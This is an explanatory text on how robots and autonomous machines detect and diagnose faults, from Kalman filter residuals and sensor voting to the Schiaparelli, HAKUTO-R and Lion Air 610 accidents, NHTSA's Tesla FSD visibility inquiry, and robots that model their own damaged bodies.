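
Many robots already compute a residual as part of their normal work. A Kalman filter, for example, is a program that keeps a running estimate of some quantity and the variance of that estimate, and updates both with each new reading. Alan Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975, published in *Automatica* in 1976) already covered statistical tests on the filter's prediction errors, which engineers call innovations.

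For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the error and its expected variance are

$$\nu = y-\hat y,\qquad V=P+R$$

where ŷ is the predicted reading, P is the variance of the prediction, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. If the model is right and nothing is broken, ν²/V averages 1, and successive errors are uncorrelated. For several sensors at once, the program adds up the squared errors, weighted by their expected variances and covariances. With three sensors, the sum averages 3 when all is well, and a limit of 14.2 gives the same 0.27% rate of false alarms as before.

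Suppose the filter predicts a weight of 3 kg with a variance of 0.09, and the wrist sensor's noise has a variance of 0.16. Then V is 0.25, and the expected error is about 0.5 kg. The bad cable gives a reading of 2 kg, so the error is −1 kg, or two standard deviations.

The filter then corrects its estimate by a fraction P/V of the error, here 0.36, which gives 2.64 kg. If it assumes that the weight is constant and has no other information, its estimate falls to 2.15 kg after ten such readings. The next error averages only −0.15 kg, so the fault has almost disappeared from the test. An ordinary Kalman filter can absorb a steady fault in this way, and a slow drift even more easily.

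Beard contrasts an ordinary estimating filter, which suppresses errors as much as possible, with a detection filter, which should make the errors from certain faults easy to recognise.

Another remedy is to look back over the recent errors. The generalised likelihood ratio test compares the explanation that nothing failed with the explanation that a failure occurred, using the failure size and start time that best fit those errors. *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection* (Chow, 1976) examined the trade-offs in designing such a test.

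A program can also run several filters at once. One might assume a healthy machine, another a biased wrist sensor and another a weak shoulder motor. The filter with the best recent predictions then indicates the machine's most likely condition. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) covers this approach along with tests on residuals.

### From an alarm to the faulty part

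A single residual can show that something is wrong, but finding the faulty part usually takes several. Suppose the soup robot estimates the pot's weight from the wrist sensor, the shoulder motor and a camera that shows how full the pot is. It can then compare them in pairs:

| Faulty source | Wrist minus motor | Wrist minus camera | Motor minus camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist sensor | Large | Large | Small |
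| Shoulder motor | Large | Small | Large |
| Camera | Small | Large | Large |

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) calls such a table a fault signature matrix. Here, the robot uses it to compare three estimates of the soup's weight and find the one that disagrees with the other two. With a lid on the pot, the robot can't use the camera's estimate, and only the wrist-motor comparison remains. It could then detect a fault in either source but couldn't tell which one was faulty.

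A designer can also build a separate residual for each fault, as *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes. Each residual responds only to its own fault. Sheikhi and colleagues note that such a bank of filters handles several simultaneous faults easily, but has stricter requirements for the machine. To separate every fault completely, the machine needs at least as many measured outputs as possible faults.

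Beard's detection filter uses the direction of the error instead. If the sensors measure the whole state of the machine, a designer can choose D so that every part of the error e between the real and simulated states fades at the same rate λ. When actuator i fails, the error obeys

$$\dot e=-\lambda e+b_i\,n(t)$$

where b is the column of B for that actuator and n(t) is the unknown size of the failure at time t. Once the starting error has faded, e always points along b, however large the failure is and however it varies.

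In a cart with one motor on each side, for example, a weak motor makes the cart slower than the simulation and turns it toward that motor's side. The ratio of the speed error to the turning error identifies the motor, and the size of the errors shows how much force it has lost. A failed sensor is harder to identify because its error usually varies within a plane. If two sensors share the same plane, the direction of the error doesn't show which one failed.

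Some methods estimate the size of a fault directly. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Quadrotor Motor Efficiency via Residual Minimization*, Cheng and Cheng (2025) repeatedly fit a drone's model to its most recent flight data by finding the motor efficiencies that minimize the difference between the model's predictions and the data. In simulation, when motors hit their limits, these estimates had smaller spikes than a Kalman filter's.

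Once the program has identified the fault, it can reconfigure the machine. The soup robot, for example, could ignore its wrist sensor and use the motor's estimate of the weight. Beard describes two ways to choose the new configuration. A stored table that pairs each failure with a response is fast, while an algorithm that redesigns the controller when the fault occurs is more flexible. He assumes that the computer running the program is completely reliable, which is a large assumption for a modern robot.

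*Physical AI* calculates how much detection and recovery improve the success rate of a 50-stage job. If each stage succeeds 98% of the time and one failure ruins the job, only 36% of jobs succeed. Halving the failure rate to 1% per stage raises this to 61%. If the failure rate stays at 2% but the robot detects 90% of its failures and recovers from 80% of those, about 76% of jobs succeed. The 90% detection rate resembles what safety standards call diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a machine's own checks find.

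### Faults that escape detection

Different faults can produce the same data. In the motor example, a sensor with a bias of −2 reads 8 at a command of 10. A motor that has lost 20% of its force actually turns at 8, so the reading and the residual are the same. No calculation on these numbers can tell the two faults apart.

Changing the command can distinguish a biased sensor from a weak motor. At a command of 5, the biased sensor still gives a residual of −2, while the weak motor gives −1. Sheikhi and colleagues call this active diagnosis and consider it promising but underexplored, partly because the best test input is often hard to compute. Beard suggests using test signals too weak to disturb normal work, or testing parts while they are idle.

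Other faults remain hidden whatever the machine does. If a cart on a level, frictionless floor measures only its acceleration, halving the motor force has the same effect as doubling the load, at every command. Sheikhi and colleagues count a fault as detectable only if it produces inputs and outputs that no healthy machine could produce. For linear systems, an engineer can use matrix algebra to check this before building the machine, and can add a sensor if the fault is undetectable.

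Voting among sensors can fail when one cause damages several of them at once. Suppose each of three wrist sensors has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. Suppose there is also a 0.05% chance that something damages all three together, such as water in a shared connector. The machine is then more likely to lose its majority of working sensors to a shared cause than to separate failures. If all three show the same wrong weight, the program finds no disagreement. Sensors that work on different principles, such as a force sensor and a camera, share fewer causes of failure.

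A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller adjusts the command to a motor to keep its measured speed at 10. If the motor loses 20% of its force, the controller raises the command from 10 to 12.5 and the speed returns to 10, so a monitor that checks only the speed does not detect the fault. If instead the speed sensor reads 2 too low, the controller speeds the motor up until the sensor reads 10. The motor then runs at 12, 20% too fast, but the recorded speed error is zero.

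*Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (Garcia, Salguero and colleagues, 2026) describes the same masking in robot arms. Its remedy is to monitor the commands as well as the motion. In the motor example, the residual includes the command, so it is −2.5 for the weak motor and −2 for the biased sensor, although the measured speed is perfect in both cases. Compensation also uses up the motor's reserve. If the largest possible command is 13, the controller can mask a loss of up to about 23%, beyond which the speed falls.

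The model may also be wrong. Suppose that on a cold morning, stiff grease in the shoulder makes the soup robot's motor estimate 0.6 kg too high. This shifts the residual by 1.2 standard deviations, in the same direction as the chafed cable would, and the cumulative sum with a limit of 5 raises an alarm after about 19 samples. The robot then wrongly identifies the wrist sensor as faulty. In 2023, software on the lunar lander HAKUTO-R similarly rejected a correct altitude reading. Damage to a robot's body, such as a bent limb, also makes the model wrong.

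A designer can raise the alarm limit to tolerate such mismatches, but the machine will then miss small faults. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a more selective method, in which the designer records the healthy machine and then tunes the filter so that the mismatches in the recordings contribute as little as possible to the residual. How well this works depends on the recordings, so if nobody recorded the machine on a cold morning, the grease will still cause a false alarm.

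### Learned detectors and physical models

Khalastchi and Kalech argue in a standard survey, *On fault detection and diagnosis in robotic systems*, that robots have unusual requirements that challenge traditional fault diagnosis. A robot's load, floor and task may change within an hour, and it is hard to write equations for all of them. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) lists the lack of accurate models for complex, nonlinear systems as a weakness of model-based diagnosis. This weakness is one reason to learn the detector from data instead.

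Learned fault detectors are now common in research on walking robots. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a neural network to recognise failed actuators from a history of readings, because readings from a single moment aren't always enough. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a network to estimate the probability of a fault in each of 12 joints from the last five observations of a robot's legs. Both networks learn from faults that researchers programmed into a simulator, so the correct labels are always known, but nobody can supply such labels for faults that haven't yet happened on a real robot.

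A learned model can predict a machine's healthy behaviour accurately and still be poor at diagnosing faults. Ziegler and colleagues tried to find faulty sensors in a robot controlled by a neural network, using only the network's inputs and outputs. They built a simpler model that splits each joint command into a regular gait and corrections from individual sensors. When a correction is unusual for that point in the stride, their program adds up how much each sensor contributed to it. This model identified the faulty sensor for 27 of 37 simulated faults. A learned model made of decision trees predicted healthy commands equally well but identified the faulty sensor for only 5.

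When the simpler model ran live and repaired the readings it identified as faulty, the robot walked properly in 382 of 640 trials, compared with 259 without repair. A cruder detector, which counted unusual readings, never raised an alarm. Ziegler and colleagues set its limit at the highest value seen in healthy runs and did not test other limits.

These results call for some caution. Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of the 22 main faults partly because an early version of the method did well on them. With repair based on earlier recordings, walking improved from 92 to 219 of 288 trials on those faults, but only from 167 to 210 of 352 on the others. The live detector gave no false alarms in 64 fault-free trials of 20 seconds each, but that is only 21 minutes in all. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate, 5.7% per trial, would still allow a false alarm about every six minutes.

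The choice of signal seems to matter at least as much as the learning. Garcia and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on different residuals from a simulated arm to distinguish normal operation, a weak motor, extra friction and vibration. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network was right in 81.67% of 3,000 test runs when it used the difference between commanded and planned torque, and in 84.69% when it used the team's own residual, which is based on power. It was right in 97.17% when it used an established residual that compares the arm's momentum with what a model predicts from the commands. All the faults were in one known joint, so the task was easier than a real diagnosis.

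*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) compares recurrent neural networks, which learn from sequences of data, with a simpler indicator that needs no neural network. The networks often gave false alarms before the dangerous manoeuvre had begun. The simpler indicator gave at least 83% fewer of these, but its warnings came later, on average 0.44 seconds before the loss of control. The comparison covers only one type of drone. The data contained 49 flights that lost control and only 6 normal ones, which probably explains why the networks learned normal flight badly.

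Physical models also have an advantage with severe faults. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* explains that engineers often prefer physical models because they need predictions that hold over a wide range, including when a fault is large. A model fitted to data from a healthy machine may have no relevant data to draw on once a motor has lost half its force. Some recent designs combine the two approaches. *LaplaceDiag* (2026), for example, learns to predict a machine's behaviour from data, then keeps most of that model fixed and looks for changes in each actuator's effect.

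Most of this evidence comes from tests that are easier than ordinary use. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that researchers often test both model-based and learned methods for drones in simulation or in simple flight, such as hovering. Even RflyMAD, a public dataset of drone faults that includes real flights, consists mostly of simulated flights. Testers usually have to create the faults themselves, and VALU3S's *Failure Detection and Diagnosis (FDD) in Robotic Systems* warns that they can't be confident of covering every possible fault. Changing a number in the data stream may not reproduce a real fault's effects on the rest of the machine, and breaking a real part may damage the robot.

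## Telling a failing sensor from a surprising world

The soup robot misdiagnosed a working wrist sensor as faulty because the grease in its shoulder was cold. A sensor reading can differ from the expected value because the sensor is faulty, the world differs from the software's model, or another input to the comparison is wrong. The mismatch alone isn't enough to identify which of these is the cause.

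Suppose a drone is flying level, 100 m above a field, when its computed height drops to 70 m. The software gets this height from the distance r that a downward-pointing altimeter measures and the angle θ by which the drone is tilted:

$$h=r\cos\theta$$

The altimeter may have developed a bias of −30 m, or the drone may have reached a hill 30 m high. The altimeter may also be correctly reading 100 m while a faulty tilt sensor reports an angle of 46 degrees, which leads the software to calculate a height of about 70 m. A drone with a biased altimeter should ignore it. A drone over a hill may need to climb, and a drone with a faulty tilt sensor should keep using the altimeter and ignore the tilt reading. If the software picks the wrong explanation, it discards accurate data and relies on faulty data to steer.

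Two space landers crashed after their software treated misleading sensor readings as accurate. An airliner crashed after its software acted on readings from one faulty sensor without comparing them with those from the identical sensor on the other side of the nose.

### Schiaparelli: a correct radar and a wrong angle

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. It was meant to slow down under a parachute, drop the parachute, and brake with thrusters almost to the ground. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up those rotations to track its attitude, the direction it was pointing. Tolker-Nielsen chaired the inquiry as ESA's inspector general, and his report, *ExoMars 2016* (2017), reconstructs what happened from the lander's transmissions.

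The parachute opened at 14:45 UTC on 19 October, and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. One rotation rate went above the IMU's limit, so the IMU set a flag to show that its reading was saturated. For as long as the flag stayed on, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the limit rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth, so its net rotation was small. The attitude error therefore grew roughly in proportion to the time T that the flag stayed on:

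$$\text{error}\approx\omega_{\max}T$$

The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. According to ESA's preliminary account, *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the saturation lasted about one second. By then, the computed attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down. These figures imply a limit rate of very roughly 165 degrees per second. At that rate, a 15-millisecond flag would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees.

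The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli hung almost straight under its parachute. Its radar came on at 14:46:19 and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance to an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's computed angle from the vertical. At a distance of 3.7 km, for example, an angle of 165 degrees gives

$$h=3.7\ \text{km}\times\cos 165^\circ\approx-3.6\ \text{km}$$

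According to this calculation, the lander was 3.6 km underground. No part of the software checked whether that was possible.

The software compared the radar's measurements with the IMU's and correctly found them inconsistent. But the designers had assumed that any inconsistency would come from the radar. They had also reasoned that the lander couldn't land without a radar, so after the check had failed for more than five seconds, the software used the radar anyway. Using the radar was right, because it was working, but the software combined its correct distance with the wrong attitude, which it still treated as correct.

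The negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it. The thrusters started, but the software was programmed to stop them when the lander's energy fell below a threshold. For each kilogram of the lander, the energy is

$$E=gh+\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

where g is the strength of gravity, about 3.7 m/s² on Mars, and v is the vertical speed. With h at −3.6 km, the first term is about −13,000 joules. Even at 150 m/s, the speed at which Schiaparelli eventually hit the ground, the second term is only about 11,000 joules, so the total is negative. The software shut down the thrusters after 3 seconds, the shortest time it allowed. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they should have fired for 30. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface some 34 seconds later.

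Schiaparelli's software could have detected the error from the radar, which was receiving echoes from the ground. If the lander had really been upside down, the radar would have pointed at the sky and received none, so Tolker-Nielsen calls the computed attitude "clearly impossible". The radar could also have measured the lander's tilt from the vertical, which would have given the software a value to replace the wrong one. The inquiry board believed that a landing might still have been possible after the saturation if the software had been designed to use this information.

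The board recommended several checks based on what is physically possible. An altitude can't be negative, for instance, and it can't change from 3.7 km to a negative number in one second. Such checks can reject a result without first finding out which input is wrong, but each one catches only some errors. An attitude error of 60 degrees would have halved the computed altitude to 1.85 km, which would have passed the test for a negative number, though a limit on sudden changes would probably have caught it.

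The IMU was not faulty. Because it sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, its accelerometers also responded to rotation, and investigators used the accelerometer data to confirm the measured rates. The error was in people's assumptions about the IMU. When it was delivered, nobody recorded how long its saturation flag lasted, and nobody tested its behaviour in saturation afterwards. The landing simulations also left out the pulsing of a supersonic parachute's area, which the board found was enough by itself to explain the high rotation rates. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran more detailed simulations after the crash, many of them produced rotation rates above the IMU's limit.

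Tolker-Nielsen adds that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other causes. The next mission's guidance software drew heavily on Schiaparelli's, so it too could have relied on the attitude estimate without checking it. One successful landing would have been weak evidence that the software could handle a contradiction.

### HAKUTO-R: a correct altimeter and an unexpected cliff

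The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, in April 2023 after the software made the opposite choice about the lander's altimeter, a laser rangefinder. At first, the altitude the software calculated from the lander's motion agreed with the altimeter's measurements. Then the lander passed over the rim of Atlas crater. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply.

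The software filtered out any altitude reading too far from its own estimate. It classed the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on, although the rangefinder was still measuring correctly. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told SpaceNews that engineers had added the filter to protect the lander against a hardware failure.

The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its software estimated its altitude as zero. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of this error. ispace doesn't explain the rest, but by rejecting the rangefinder, the software had lost the measurement that could have corrected any further drift in its estimate. The lander then didn't touch down, which was evidence that the estimate was wrong. At 1 m/s, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of propellant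 first, fell, and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

The altimeters on both landers were right. A rule that always trusted the altimeter might have saved HAKUTO-R, but it wouldn't have saved Schiaparelli, whose software eventually used its radar altimeter. Rejecting every surprising reading would have left Schiaparelli without the radar it needed to land.

A better approach is to compare how likely each explanation was before the surprise and how well each one predicts the reading. For a sensor fault F, a cliff C and a jump J in the measured altitude, Bayes' rule gives

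$$\frac{P(F\mid J)}{P(C\mid J)}=\frac{P(J\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(J\mid C)\,P(C)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rangefinder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given minute of the descent, and that one failure in 10 would look like a 3 km jump. Over a plain, the chance of crossing a 3 km cliff in that minute might be 1 in 10 million. Such a fault is 100 times more likely than a cliff, so the filter is right to reject the reading. But if the planned route crosses the rim of a deep crater during that minute, the chance of a cliff is close to 1. The cliff is now about 100,000 times more likely than the fault, although the reading, the sensor and the software are the same.

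Something like this happened to ispace. Its lander was originally going to Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but the company changed the landing site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. Later simulations didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route. Although nothing on board had changed, a filter that was reasonable for the original site became dangerous with the new destination.

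The software could also have waited for more evidence instead of rejecting the rangefinder for good. The healthy rangefinder's readings should have kept changing in step with the lander's descent, which would have ruled out a stuck sensor. But readings from a sensor with a sudden, constant bias of 3 km would change in the same way, so it would look just like a healthy sensor over lower ground. To tell those two apart, the lander would need a map of the terrain, a camera or another altimeter.

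### Lion Air 610: one faulty sensor and no comparison

On Lion Air flight 610, the sensor was faulty. The flight left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash. The replacement had a bias of 21 degrees, which the installation test failed to detect.

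The aircraft also had a new automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. It used the angle of attack sensor on only one side of the aircraft. That side changed from one flight to the next, along with the flight computer that ran MCAS, and on this flight it was the left.

The aircraft's computers checked the sensors' electrical circuits for faults. A sensor can pass such a check and still measure from the wrong zero point, so software has to compare its readings with another source to find the bias. The other angle-of-attack sensor was the obvious choice. From the take-off roll until the end of the flight recording, the two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees.

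An alert was meant to appear in flight when the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Flight 610 met this condition more than a minute and a half before MCAS first moved the tail to push the nose down. But a software mistake had made the alert work only with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 and judged that it didn't affect safety. Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots, since MCAS didn't use it.

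The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The first officer pulled on the control column with up to 46 kg of force as the aircraft descended. Neither the manuals nor the pilots' training had mentioned MCAS. KNKT judged its design and certification inadequate.

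How precisely a machine has to diagnose a contradiction depends partly on whether it can do without the disputed information. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is faulty, but the software could still have switched MCAS off whenever they disagreed, leaving the pilots to fly an otherwise controllable aircraft. Schiaparelli, however, needed an altitude to land.

There was other evidence against the left sensor. The sensor triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. KNKT notes that the cockpit instruments contradicted this warning, since they showed a fairly level aircraft at a fairly high speed. A program that checked the measured angle against speed and pitch might have found the contradiction even if the second sensor had failed too.

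The ground crew had faced the same diagnostic problem the night before. The faulty sensor also corrupted the left side's airspeed and altitude, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both. The previous crew reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, so an engineer flushed the left-hand air-pressure system and released the aircraft. Flushing is the repair for a faulty pressure reading, but the fault was in the angle-of-attack sensor. The maintenance instructions for the missing alert included a test of the angle-of-attack values, but those for the airspeed and altitude alerts did not.

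These three cases show that choosing the wrong explanation can be fatal, and that each machine already had information that could have exposed the error. They can't show how often software makes this error, because they come from accident reports, and investigators rarely write about a filter that correctly rejected a bad reading.

### When every sensor works and the machine still can't see

A working camera facing a low sun can fail to show a car ahead. This is called degraded perception, where sensing is too poor for the task even though no component is broken. Fog, smoke and dust can also cause it. Checking the camera's electronics won't reveal the problem, because the camera is correctly recording the light that reaches it.

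Glare also changes what it means when the software detects nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a car ahead, and the software detects 99% of cars in clear air but only 30% in glare. Suppose also that it never reports a car that isn't there. If it detects nothing in clear air, the chance that a car is there falls to about 0.1%:

$$\frac{0.10\times0.01}{0.10\times0.01+0.90}\approx0.001$$

If it detects nothing in glare, the chance is still about 7%:

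$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90}\approx0.07$$

Software that doesn't account for the glare will underestimate the chance of a car ahead by a factor of about 65, because it treats a failure to detect a car as evidence that the road is empty.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this kind of error contributed to Tesla crashes. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor.

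NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage of investigation. The summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

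In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The alert matters because the driver is the main safeguard, and a driver who can see the sun's glare may still not know that the software can't see through it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the problem or of their responsibility to step in.

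Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, about seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. Tesla has also said that a newer technique, direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of vision from glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it. NHTSA asked for this information in its July letter, along with test results in fog, smoke and glare.

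In its letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers. It also asks about public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision. Drivers who believe Musk's broader claim may be slower to take over when the software gives no warning.

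None of this establishes that the cars have a defect. NHTSA's summary says the available data "raise concerns", and its July letter still calls the defect alleged. The letter gave Tesla until 12 August to answer.

The crash count is also a poor measure of how often degraded perception causes accidents. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher. But nine crashes among 2.4 million vehicles might be few if the cars drove many millions of miles in glare and fog without an accident. Estimating the risk would require both the number of crashes and the miles driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for separate figures for clear weather and poor visibility.

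### Software that predicts when perception will fail

Engineers can detect degraded perception by training a second program, called a learned monitor, to predict the perception software's mistakes. They run the perception software on recorded drives, compare its output with correct labels, and mark the moments when it missed something. The monitor then looks for signs in the images, or in the perception software's internal calculations, that came before those misses. In use, it estimates the chance that perception is failing now.

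This approach measures roughly the right thing, since the driver cares about missed cars, not brightness. But the monitor can learn only from mistakes that somebody found and labelled. If nobody noticed that the software had missed a grey van in dust, the monitor learns that perception was working well at that moment. Labels from a different kind of sensor can help, since a radar or laser scanner on a test car may detect the van that the camera missed.

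Another type of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, without needing a list of past mistakes. It measures how far a new image is from the images the software learned from. A common method uses the features of the image, a list of numbers f that the neural network computes on the way to its answer. If μ is the average of those numbers over the training images and Σ describes how they vary together, the squared distance is

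$$d^2=(f-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. The monitor raises an alarm when d² exceeds a limit, much as a fault detector does with a residual.

Other methods compare the answers of several separately trained networks. If the networks disagree about an image, their training data probably included too few images like it. But they can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they all learned from the same data. The simplest method uses a single network's confidence in its answer, but networks can be highly confident about images unlike anything in their training data.

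Software can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly. A bus with a strange advertisement on its side may look very different from the training data, but the software still detects it easily. It is more dangerous to assume that the software will get familiar inputs right. Thousands of training images may show low sun, so an image with glare looks familiar, but a car hidden in the glare is no easier to see. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions, so a monitor that only looks for unfamiliar images could miss the situations under investigation.

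False alarms limit how sensitive either type of monitor can be. Researchers often compare detectors of unfamiliar inputs by setting each to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then reporting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The other 5% of familiar inputs trigger false alarms. A car's monitor that ran once a second at that setting would raise about 180 false alarms an hour.

Even a monitor that catches nearly every real problem would then be hard to trust. Suppose perception is seriously degraded in one second out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of those seconds. The share of its alarms that are real is

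$$\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.05}\approx0.019$$

About 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. To limit false alarms to one every 10 hours, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003% per check. Combining evidence over several seconds helps, as it does with a biased wrist sensor, but glare can appear as soon as a car comes over a hill, and at 30 m/s the car travels 150 m in five seconds. Consecutive images are also very similar, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by others.

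A company therefore has to choose between missed failures and unnecessary warnings or braking. In its letter, NHTSA requires Tesla to provide the alarm thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of its detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA also asks whether changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility affected how many real problems the software missed.

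Counts of correct detections can make a monitor look better than it is. If the software recognises glare half a second before a crash, a table of results may count that as a correct detection, even though the driver has no time to react. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 m before touching the brake. NHTSA therefore also asks how long the software takes to recognise each condition and how long after that it alerts the driver. A useful test would count a detection as correct only if the warning came early enough for the driver to avoid the crash.

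Engineers can also program the software to check how far the cameras can see. If a map shows lane markings for the next 200 m but the cameras detect them for only 40 m, something is probably reducing their range, and the car can slow down before the software determines whether the cause is fog, glare or a dirty lens. The check can be wrong if snow covers the markings or workers have repainted the road. The ambiguity is then the same as it was for HAKUTO-R over the crater rim, but slowing down is a reasonable response to most of the explanations. The software can also check whether a car ahead has disappeared from its record without turning off or changing lanes. Cars don't vanish from roads, so this is better evidence of a perception problem than of an empty lane.

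## Judging how badly the body is damaged

Detecting faults with a model works only while the model is right. Suppose the soup robot knocks its arm against a door frame and bends the forearm. Every joint sensor still reports the correct angle, but the hand is no longer where the software calculates, and the size of the error depends on the arm's pose. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) give a broken leg as a typical example of damage that is hard to sense directly, because no motor or sensor has failed.

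The robot also has to use its damaged body to examine the damage. To learn how far the forearm has bent, it must move the forearm with a motor that the same knock may have weakened and watch the result through a camera that may have shifted on its mount.

A body can also break in far more ways than a sensor can. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) count 54 ways to cut or melt a plastic actuator whose walls form a lattice. Combinations of up to three injuries give 26,289 damaged conditions for this one small part. A rigid limb can bend by any amount at any point, so nobody could write a separate plan for every case.

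### Choosing between rival bodies

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape by moving. The software kept several self-models at once, each a different candidate for the robot's body, and repeated these steps:

1. Find the movement on which the candidates' predictions differ most.
2. Perform it and record what the sensors read.
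3. Drop the candidates that predicted badly, and replace them with altered copies of the better ones.

One way to measure how much n candidates disagree about a movement m is the variance of their predictions:

$$D(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y_i(m)-\bar y(m)\big)^2$$

Here ŷ is the reading that candidate i predicts, and ȳ is the average of all the predictions.

Suppose the soup robot's upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, and a camera on its head measures how high the tip of the arm is above the shoulder. After the knock, the software considers three bodies. Body A is intact, B has lost the last 10 cm of its forearm, and C has a forearm that bends down by 30 degrees. Trigonometry gives the height each one predicts, in centimetres:

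| Movement | A: intact | B: shorter | C: bent | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm straight out | 0 | 0 | −15 | 50 |
| Upper arm level, forearm raised 30° | 15 | 10 | 0 | 39 |
| Arm straight up | 60 | 50 | 56 | 17 |

The robot holds its arm straight out, because D is largest there. The camera shows the tip 1 cm below the shoulder, so the software drops C, which predicted 15 cm below. It keeps A and B, which both predicted a level arm. Anyone who watched only this movement might conclude that the arm was fine.

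With C ruled out, holding the arm out again would be pointless. Raising the arm straight up, which looked like the worst of the three movements before, is now the best because A and B's predictions for it differ by 10 cm. The robot raises its arm and the tip reaches 51 cm. The software drops A, which predicted 60 cm, and tries altered copies of B. A forearm of 21 cm would explain the new reading exactly.

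Bongard's robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it began with no record of how its parts connected. After each movement, a search program adjusted 15 candidate models of its body to fit all the sensor readings so far. After 16 movements, the software used the best model as a simulator to look for a way to walk. The final model had the right arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs. When the movements were random instead of chosen, two versions of the program got the arrangement right in only 7 and 8 runs.

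The team then removed part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm, and the robot made another 16 movements. Its estimates of the leg's new length were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm when the movements were random. An error of 2.2 cm is more than a fifth of the leg's remaining length, but the models were good enough for the software to find a different gait that moved the robot forward again.

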